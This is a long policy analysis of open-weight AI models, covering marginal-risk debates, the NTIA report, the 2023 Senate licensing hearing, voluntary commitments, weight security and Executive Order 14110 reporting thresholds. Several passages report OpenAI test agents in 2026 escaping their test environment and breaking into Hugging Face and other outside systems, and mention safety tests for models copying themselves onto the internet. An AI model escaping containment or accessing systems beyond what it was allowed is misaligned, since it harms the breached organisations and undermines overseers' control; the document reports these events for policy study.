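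6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

The researchers reached different conclusions in their worked examples. For the use of open models to find software flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, and defenders can use the same tools to repair their systems first. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. A developer that kept its model closed might not stop them either, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same from an attacker as from a defender.

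They found clear harm from sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and an older bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000. But users could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, and people with no special skill could then use the result. Because open image models can run on a phone or laptop, the researchers thought it was too late to stop their spread. They recommended action against the adapted models and the images instead. Casper and colleagues later confirmed the harm, reporting that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

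Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse. Four of these, including a study of biological weapons and the paper by Seger and colleagues, gave no evidence of marginal risk. Information about dangerous pathogens is on the internet, and two experiments had found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to what they would need for an attack. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

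Seger and colleagues agreed that open-source software had done far more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They were concerned about models that would soon perform a broad range of mental tasks as well as people or better. Such models might help non-experts obtain biological weapons, or allow attacks on power grids and other essential systems. The paper concludes that for some of these models, the danger of release would outweigh the benefits, at least at first.

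Their case depends on a difference between software and AI. Publishing a program's code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people look for flaws and fixes are easy to distribute. They expected releasing a powerful model's weights to help attackers more. Attackers could remove safeguards and add new abilities, while defenders' research would be slow and their fixes would not reach every copy. Safety tests on a closed version would also be a poor guide to what people could do with the weights.

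They proposed that developers pursue the benefits of openness by other means, such as gradual release and deeper access for selected researchers and auditors. A company could also give more people a say in its decisions without giving them the model. They said governments should be ready to use liability, fines or licences if voluntary measures failed. These alternatives preserve much of the benefit for research, but less of the benefit for small companies and individuals. A researcher admitted to a secure system still depends on the developer's permission, and a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers needs a model it can run there.

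The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what to do before the evidence is available. Kapoor and colleagues want critics to show that a release adds risk, which guards against restrictions based on fear. In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum (2024), the head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, similarly asked governments to measure the risk left after other precautions and the benefits lost by restricting a useful technology. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risk first, because the best evidence of a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. Their position is stronger where the possible harm is extreme, but the demand for evidence makes more sense for spam or crude propaganda, where society can adapt after the fact.

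Marginal risk has another weakness when applied to one model at a time, as Manning's remark about Falcon illustrates. If a similar model is already available, each new release seems to add almost nothing. Suppose each of ten releases raises some risk by 2% over the one before. Each increase looks unimportant, but together they raise the risk by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). An assessment that compares each model only with the latest open one will miss most of this increase. A regulator could avoid the problem by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a given year.

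The positions have since moved closer together. In a 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues, including both Bommasani and Seger, treat open models as valuable and call for better ways to make them safe.

### The NTIA report of July 2024

The American government adopted the language of marginal risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked for a report on open weights, which NTIA published in July 2024 after collecting 332 public comments. The report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), covers models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples are models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. A model counts even if the developer has added safeguards.

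NTIA chose to leave developers free to publish weights for the time being, without ruling out later restrictions. One reason it waited was that a ban would make open models harder to study, because researchers would have fewer of them.

NTIA's *Recommendations* set out a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. Officials would list specific dangers, choose early signs of each, and decide in advance what level of those signs would prompt a response. Closed models would provide many of the signs, because open models will probably be able to do later what the best closed models can do now. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and advised the government to measure it, because a restriction works best before an ability appears in any open model.

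Possible responses included keeping weights off hosting sites, allowing access only through a developer's servers, and barring distribution. NTIA thought such measures would need significant evidence because they would burden developers, and would work only if other countries took a similar approach. In many cases, it expected other precautions, such as controls on dangerous physical materials or better email filters, to be more effective.

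NTIA acknowledged two difficulties with the plan. The government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model.

### Whether later models weaken the finding

By mid-2026, models with released weights were only months behind closed ones. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in cyber ability, a delay of about six months overall and four for cyber. By comparison, NTIA had taken five months just to get from its request for comments to its report.

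The government has carried out some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, but often too late to influence a release. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model became available to download. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The biology result measures how often the model refuses, not how much it would help someone build a weapon.

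Evidence of misuse has also grown. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found no successful criminal use of open models to discover software flaws. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. CrowdStrike's report shows that the broader threat of AI-assisted hacking is real, but the number of countries doesn't establish how much the open weights helped, since the hackers might have managed with a closed model or older tools.

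Some Chinese developers have become more cautious. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. They may have done so partly because China's Commerce Ministry had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Anthropic offered its closed Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. By NTIA's reasoning, when a developer considers its closed model too dangerous for the public, open models could pose similar dangers the following year.

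There is also evidence on the other side. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. OpenAI had kept the weights private, but this did not prevent the attack. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that Hugging Face had defended itself with open models because it could not access sufficiently capable closed ones. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that government restrictions are now a greater danger than open models.

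These developments weaken NTIA's finding for cyberattacks, where open models have become much more capable and criminals are using them. The finding still largely holds for less capable models and for risks such as spam. Weaker refusals raise concern about biological weapons but do not prove added danger. A stronger case for restrictions would not make them easier to enforce, because Chinese companies now release many of the most capable open-weight models, and an American rule that stopped only American developers would leave those models available.

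## The Senate hearing of May 2023 and the proposals for licensing

A government that wants to keep a dangerous model from spreading has to act before anyone publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Licensing would let it do so by requiring developers to get official permission to build or release certain models. OpenAI's chief executive proposed licensing to the US Senate in May 2023, and two senators took up the idea in September.

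An earlier open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was dated 22 March, about a week after GPT-4's release. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

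The signatories also wanted lasting reforms, including new regulators, official tracking of very capable systems and large computing facilities, and liability for harm. They asked for more transparent AI systems but did not ask developers to publish weights. They proposed watermarking partly to trace leaked models.

### The hearing of 16 May

In May 2023, the Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses: Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a computer-made copy of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Hendrix (2023) published a record of the session in *Transcript*. Three weeks after the hearing, the subcommittee wrote to Meta about LLaMA.

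Blumenthal then said that the law should make AI companies test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He suggested scorecards resembling nutrition labels and cited a federal test as a model. In that test, the National Institute of Standards and Technology measures the accuracy of companies' face recognition products, and companies can take part without publishing their software. He also wanted to ban some uses of AI and hold companies liable for harm.

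Altman favored the scorecards and said companies should publish their test results, including a model's weaknesses, and have outside auditors check them. Marcus pointed out that memorization makes test scores hard to interpret without knowing the training data. He said Altman presumably knew what data GPT-4 was trained on, but the others in the room did not. Marcus thought it might be enough for an enforcement body, rather than the public, to examine the data and test the model.

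When Senator John Kennedy asked Montgomery what she meant by transparency, she said it meant disclosing the training data, the model and how the model performs. She also wanted people to know when they were dealing with a machine. Nobody at the hearing asked for the public release of weights. The witnesses largely agreed about disclosure but disagreed about whether a company should need a license.

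Altman told Kennedy that he would create an agency that licensed any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would check the results.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the line for licensing should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used in training, though the figure would have to change as methods improved. He preferred to define the line by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He did not want the strictest rules to reach small companies, researchers or open-source models below that line. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems, not for systems with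 the abilities of existing ones.

Montgomery argued for regulating uses of AI. Under what IBM called precision regulation, a company using AI in elections would face strict duties that would not apply to someone using the same model for a harmless purpose. For high-risk uses, companies would have to assess the effects on the public and test for bias. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she opposed a new agency but conceded that some tools might need a licence. Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at the intended use may miss the danger. This problem is serious for general-purpose models because their developers cannot list the uses in advance.

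Marcus proposed reviewing AI systems much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs. Before a company offered a system to 100 million people, outside scientists would review the company's evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could order their withdrawal.

The pause proposed in the open letter had little support at the hearing. Marcus had signed the letter, but said he did so to draw attention to the problem and would rather delay mass release than research. Altman said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, but he preferred safety standards to a fixed delay. Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world would not wait.

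### How a licensing system would work

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described what such a system would need. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper focused on foundation models that might be capable enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that users find ways around safeguards, and that models spread quickly, as LLaMA had. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it.

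Under their plan, researchers, companies and consumer representatives would first agree on standards for how to test a model and what to do about the results. Governments could later make these standards law. In 2023 many of the necessary tests did not exist.

Regulators would also need information, which they could obtain in several ways:

- registration of frontier projects
- documents describing a model and how the company developed it
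- results of risk assessments and outside tests
- reports of serious accidents
- audits, inspections and answers to official questions
- disclosures from employees, whom the law would protect from retaliation

The researchers did not ask companies to hand over weights. They worried that even the documents could help an adversary, so they advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed and show it to few staff. They wanted outside testers to have enough access to try the model as a customer would, which is less than the white-box access that Casper and colleagues later argued for.

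Finally, a regulator could enforce the rules by publicly naming companies that broke them, imposing fines or, in extreme cases, barring offenders from the market. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where other measures seemed inadequate, and thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers too much.

The proposals included two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would permit wide release, like the approval of a drug. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model, or a company can use it internally, before its release. Similarly, American law already requires builders of experimental aircraft to get a special certificate before test flights.

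The researchers suggested covering models whose training used more computing than a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). A company can calculate this amount before training, and one that can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply. The threshold becomes less accurate as better methods produce more capable models with the same computing, so they suggested lowering it over time.

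Open release creates another gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a second company trains it further with 5 × 10^25:

6 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The finished model is over the threshold, although neither company used that much computing itself. Exploiting this gap is expensive, since the second company in this example still pays for almost half the computing. As a possible remedy, the paper suggests minimal rules for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. These rules would cover smaller models only when their developers wanted to publish them.

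Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good that lowers costs and lets academics study large models. They also judged dangerous capabilities by an early version of the marginal-risk test. However, they thought it might be wise to hold back frontier models until developers could show that release was safe. They compared a dangerous ability to a software flaw that researchers keep quiet until the company has a fix ready.

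### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley released an outline for legislation in early September 2023. Blumenthal called it the first tough, comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections and hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to the law blog Inside Privacy (2023). Besides licensing, the outline covered liability, national security, transparency and the protection of consumers and children.

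The senators' proposal combined Altman's approach with Montgomery's. As quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), it would have required licences for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for models with high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. This went further than Altman or Anderljung and colleagues, who had reserved licences for models more dangerous than those of 2023. Because the proposal gave GPT-4 only as an example, a developer with a slightly weaker model could not tell whether it needed a licence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that lawmakers would first have to define the key elements.

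The entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists risk management and cooperation with audits by an independent body among the duties of licensed developers. Hawley had told the witnesses in May that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that oversee them, and that he would rather let injured people sue. The framework included both an oversight body and a right to sue. *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes that right as covering breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms.

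To increase transparency, the senators proposed requiring developers to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give researchers the data they need to evaluate a model. They did not propose requiring developers to publish weights, and their proposed export controls could have restricted publication. According to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), the senators wanted to use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of AI technology to adversary nations. If Congress had applied those controls to weights, a company could not have posted them on a public website, where people in any country can download them.

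The outline never became law.

### One model under a licensing scheme

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model that will take 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, twice the suggested threshold. If a government adopted the main options that Anderljung and colleagues describe, the process might go like this:

1. Before training, the company registers the project and applies for a development licence. It explains how it will protect the weights from theft, trains small versions to predict what the full model will be able to do, and assesses the risks.
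2. During training, its staff test saved copies of the unfinished model in case a dangerous ability appears early.
3. After training, the company and outside experts test the model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it follows its developers' intentions. They find that it can help design vaccines, but that without strong safeguards it can also predict which variants of a pathogen would escape a vaccine.
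4. The regulator grants a deployment licence on condition that the company checks who its customers are, limits fine-tuning and monitors use.
5. Every three months, the company repeats a shorter version of the assessment, because users may have found new ways to get more out of the model.
6. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the company restricts or withdraws it. If it refuses, the regulator revokes the licence.

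A company that sells the model through an API can meet these conditions. One that publishes the weights cannot.

| Licence condition | Model offered through an API | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers | The company can turn people away | Anyone can download a copy or pass one on |
| Limit fine-tuning | The company decides what customers may change | Holders can fine-tune the model in private |
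| Monitor use | The company can examine requests | The company receives no data from private copies |
| Withdraw the model | The company switches off access | Existing copies keep working |
| Obey a revoked licence | The service ends | The company can stop distributing the file, but others can continue |

The scheme would still allow some open releases. If tests showed that severe harm was extremely unlikely, even after users later improved the model, Anderljung and colleagues would add no restrictions. If the results were unclear, they would consider keeping the weights from high-risk recipients and watching for new evidence for perhaps a year. If nobody could control a model's severe risks, they say the company should not release it and should consider deleting it.

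A regulator can provisionally approve a model offered through an API and correct a mistake later. If the weights are published, it has to judge at the outset everything that people might do with the model for years. A cautious regulator will therefore refuse some open releases that it would have allowed through an API. Marcus's proposed agency would face the same difficulty if it ordered the withdrawal of a product whose weights had already been published.

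### Objections to licensing and the replies

Senator Dick Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them. Large companies may ask for regulation because it can protect them from competitors. Marcus warned of rules that do little except keep small companies out, and Blumenthal also worried that rules could help big companies grow bigger.

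A fixed licensing cost would weigh more heavily on smaller developers. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one, the amount IBM estimated for its small Granite model. Altman responded that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller organizations. A high threshold for licensing protects companies that stay well below the frontier, but it does less for the competitors the leaders have most reason to fear, newcomers trying to reach the frontier.

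Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power. Altman replied that a small number of frontier developers would be easier to watch, and that thousands of businesses could still build products on OpenAI's API. The first point is reasonable on safety grounds, but the second does not answer Booker, because those businesses would depend on OpenAI's prices and permission.

Critics also doubted that a regulator could do the job. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that even if Congress created ten agencies, the companies would "run circles around" them unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that a regulator without enough experts might come to depend on the companies it oversees. They suggested consulting a wide range of groups, rotating officials between posts, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry.

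*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a way to start regulating with limited expertise. The law would first set broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how companies met them, while the government urgently hired more staff and gradually wrote more specific rules. The paper assumes that a new regulator can judge a company's safety practices better than it can write detailed rules. This approach suits a system of supervision and fines but fits licensing less well, because a regulator that has to approve each model needs experts from the first application, and a vague standard gives applicants little idea of how to pass.

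Hawley's alternative, lawsuits, would require less expertise from the government. Marcus replied that a case can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, such as for mass-produced false information. Lawsuits also come after the harm, which is too late for a biological attack. They work better for ordinary injuries such as discrimination in hiring. Montgomery said companies were already responsible for that discrimination, whether or not they used AI.

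The dispute over open models sharpened that autumn. On 25 October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published an open letter in favour of licensing. Six days later, just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories, who included Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accepted that people could misuse open models but said the same of closed ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that it was naive at best to see tight proprietary control as the only protection against large-scale harm. They added that hasty regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

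The signatories did not mention licensing, and acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. Their argument still applies to licensing, which would make the most capable open models harder to publish. But the statement does not explain how to recognize a model that is too dangerous to release, or what to do if public scrutiny reveals a serious danger after thousands of people have copied the weights.

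Supporters of licensing usually reply that open models would be exempt because they are less capable. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, when open models are only months behind closed ones. If the threshold for a licence stays at a fixed level of danger, open models will reach it and need licences. If it rises as the leading models improve, open models can remain exempt, but people will be able to publish models with abilities that once required a licence. Lawmakers would have to decide whether they are regulating the leading companies or particular dangers.

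### OpenAI's call for national rules in September 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject on 9 September 2026, after some of its AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the company was also concerned that AI could speed up its own development. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for binding safety rules based on what models can do.

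Much of Lehane's request resembles Altman's testimony. Lehane wanted common tests, assessment by independent experts, and rules only for the few laboratories with the most capable systems. He also asked for stronger cybersecurity and shared ways to measure how far AI is automating AI research.

| | Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a capability or computing threshold | Those of the few leading laboratories |
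| Permission | A new agency grants and revokes licences | No mention of licences |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Independent technical assessments |
| Information | Published test results and known weaknesses | Clear incident-reporting rules, with notice to affected organizations |
| Open models | Lighter rules below the threshold | No weakening of open models through safety rules |

The largest change is the missing licence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published in June 2026, had proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. Lehane wanted governments to agree on when developers should slow down or stop, which could restrict a company as much as a licence would, but he did not say who would give the order.

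The duty to report incidents is more specific than anything Altman proposed at the hearing. If a model breached another organization's security during development or testing and gained access to protected systems or data, the developer would have to promptly tell that organization in writing what had happened, but would not have to share the model's weights.

OpenAI's commercial interest remains. Fortune (2026) noted that the company went against the usual assumption that businesses oppose regulation in August, when it asked California to add to its AI safety law. Lehane argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories now largely set their own rules. Public rules would reduce the laboratories' power over safety decisions, but his argument does not show that they would make it easier for a new company to compete.

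Lehane wrote that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, but he expected open models to come closer to the abilities of today's leading systems. If an open model reached a level at which the law required its developer to monitor use or stop deployment, the developer could comply only by keeping the weights private.

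## The voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110

Congress had no licensing law ready in 2023, so the Biden administration used its existing powers. In July it obtained voluntary commitments from the leading AI companies, and in October it ordered developers to report to the government. Both measures explicitly mentioned model weights and treated them as property that a company should guard and account for. They left the decision to publish the weights to the developer.

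### The promises of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise the eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities
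2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
3. protect proprietary and unreleased model weights
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying for reports
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose
7. support research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
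8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

In the third commitment, companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to employees who needed it for their work, store the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insiders who might leak them. Companies remained free to publish their weights because the commitment covered only unreleased ones. Meta joined on 21 July, three days after it put Llama 2 online for anyone to download.

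Keeping its weights secret was probably the easiest promise for a company that sells access to a closed model, because secrecy already benefits it commercially and legally. The company gains nothing comparable from telling a government about a model's dangers.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. It named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of current models, so neither was covered. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best existing model. Under either version, a company could meet the commitments without doing anything new for a model it was already selling.

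The commitments included no penalties for breaking them, and the White House set up no system to monitor compliance. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

### What protecting weights involves

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights. An attacker might exploit a software flaw, steal an employee's password, bribe or threaten someone with access, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre.

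The researchers described five levels of security, defined by the attackers each should withstand. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the next should stop professionals looking for an easy target. The third should withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. The fourth should withstand routine operations by leading state hacking agencies, and the fifth should withstand the most capable of those agencies when they make a theft a top priority.

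Many of the recommended measures reduce opportunities to steal the weights. A company should keep few copies, store them on tightly controlled machines, and limit the people and programs that can read them. It should also hire testers to attempt a theft.

Limiting how fast data can leave the machines helps because weights are large and a model's answers are small. The 130 GB file from the earlier example contains 1,040 gigabits. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about 17 minutes. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, the same copy would take:

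1,040,000 megabits ÷ 1 megabit per second = 1,040,000 seconds ≈ 12 days

A busy commercial service needs more than one megabit per second, so its limit would have to be higher. The limit gives security staff time to notice a theft but does not stop someone from physically removing a disk.

Besides the expense of equipment, these precautions slow down researchers who need to work with a model's weights to study or improve it. A developer that sells its model through another company's cloud service also has to trust that company's security.

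### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on information the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. Every company had published something about what its model could do, which also helps to sell the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

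Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The researchers awarded points for describing security practices for weights, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting which employees had access. No company earned all three points, and 11 earned none.

| Company | All commitments | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
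| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 17% |

The figures for Google and Amazon follow from the others. The 16 companies could earn three points each, or 48 in total, and an average of 17% amounts to eight points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, which leaves one each for Google and Amazon. The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but that would require 11 points, and five companies with at most two points each could earn no more than ten.

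The 17% measures public evidence about security, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to guard their weights but not to publish how, and Wang and colleagues accept that too much detail could help a thief. Several of the 11 companies develop few models of their own, and Meta had less to protect because its main model was already available to download.

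The lack of evidence is still a serious weakness in the commitments, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing kept its promise. At least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the researchers think others could disclose more with little harm to security.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case some of those companies earned points for things they would have done anyway.

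They recommended that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove it had done so, apply only to companies that do the relevant work, and let the public check the results. For example, a company could publish a report six months after signing.

### Bletchley and the UK's reliance on agreement

Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas, including the security of model weights. At the summit, a group of governments and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain set up its own AI Safety Institute to do this work.

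The agreement had no legal force and did not require anyone to hand over model weights. It also did not specify how much access testers would get. The level of access limits what testers can find, as it does for auditors.

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the major developers had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and the institute has since tested other unreleased models.

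Britain still has no law requiring developers to allow these tests. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to do so. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Because the arrangement is voluntary, testers can change their methods without waiting for Parliament, and a company may speak more freely to researchers who cannot fine it. But the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. A developer can refuse access, or grant it too late to be useful, without breaking any law.

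### Reports under section 4.2

President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, what the order calls dual-use foundation models. NTIA later used the same category in its study of open weights. A company had to report, on a continuing basis:

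- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned the weights and who possessed them, with the physical and cyber measures that protected them
- the results of safety tests, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers

The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for the tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to send any results they already had on several dangers, including whether a model could copy itself, help find and exploit software flaws, or help people outside governments make biological weapons.

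Developers subject to the requirement on weights had to report who owned the weights, who possessed them, and how they were protected. For example, a developer that kept one copy in its own data centre and another with a cloud company that served its customers would report that it owned the weights, that the cloud company possessed a copy, and how each of them protected its copy. Section 4.2 did not require the developer to send the weights to the government.

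The section also did not forbid developers from publishing their weights. A developer could post them online and report that it had done so, but it could then no longer give a full account of who possessed them.

The reports went to the government, so journalists and customers who wanted the test results still had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. Section 4.2 also did not provide for inspections, so officials depended on the companies' accounts.

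### The Defense Production Act and the thresholds

The president cannot create new legal duties for companies by executive order alone, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and examine industry for national defence. Under the act, the president can demand information from businesses, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model, so prison would be the stronger deterrent for executives.

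The order's basis in national defence suited a duty to report better than a duty to publish. The government can plausibly claim that it needs to know about technology that affects national defence, but it would be much harder to argue that national defence requires a company to give its weights to everyone, including foreign armies.

The order left Commerce to decide which models the rules covered. In the meantime, it applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July. It counted both decimal and whole-number operations, so a company could not avoid the duty by switching between them. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models are usually much smaller than general ones, so the higher threshold would have missed nearly all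 of them.

A common estimate of the computing used to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 1.4 trillion fragments:

6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23

The model that alarmed two senators in June took about 1/180 of the computation set as the general threshold, so it would not have been covered. Even the much larger Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024 with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, a little over a third of the threshold. The best-known open-weight models therefore fell outside the interim rule while the order was in force.

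Section 4.2 also required owners of very large computing clusters to report where they were and how powerful they were. The interim rule covered machines in a single data centre, joined by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold in:

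10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A cluster just large enough to require reporting would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes at its maximum speed. Real training takes longer because clusters never run at their maximum for long. Even so, anyone able to train a covered general model in a few weeks would probably also have a cluster to report, which gave officials a way to notice a developer that failed to report its model.

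In a separate provision, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. He did this under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The proposed rule and the revocation

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI systems. Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reporting requirement permanent. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations would notify the department every quarter of any covered work they had done or planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions about training, model weights and safety tests. Commerce also proposed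 raising the network speed threshold for a large computing cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

Commerce never finished the regulation. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The revocation ended the reporting system that Biden's order had created in a few months without Congress. A final regulation would have been harder to undo, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal to repeal a rule and consider public comments.

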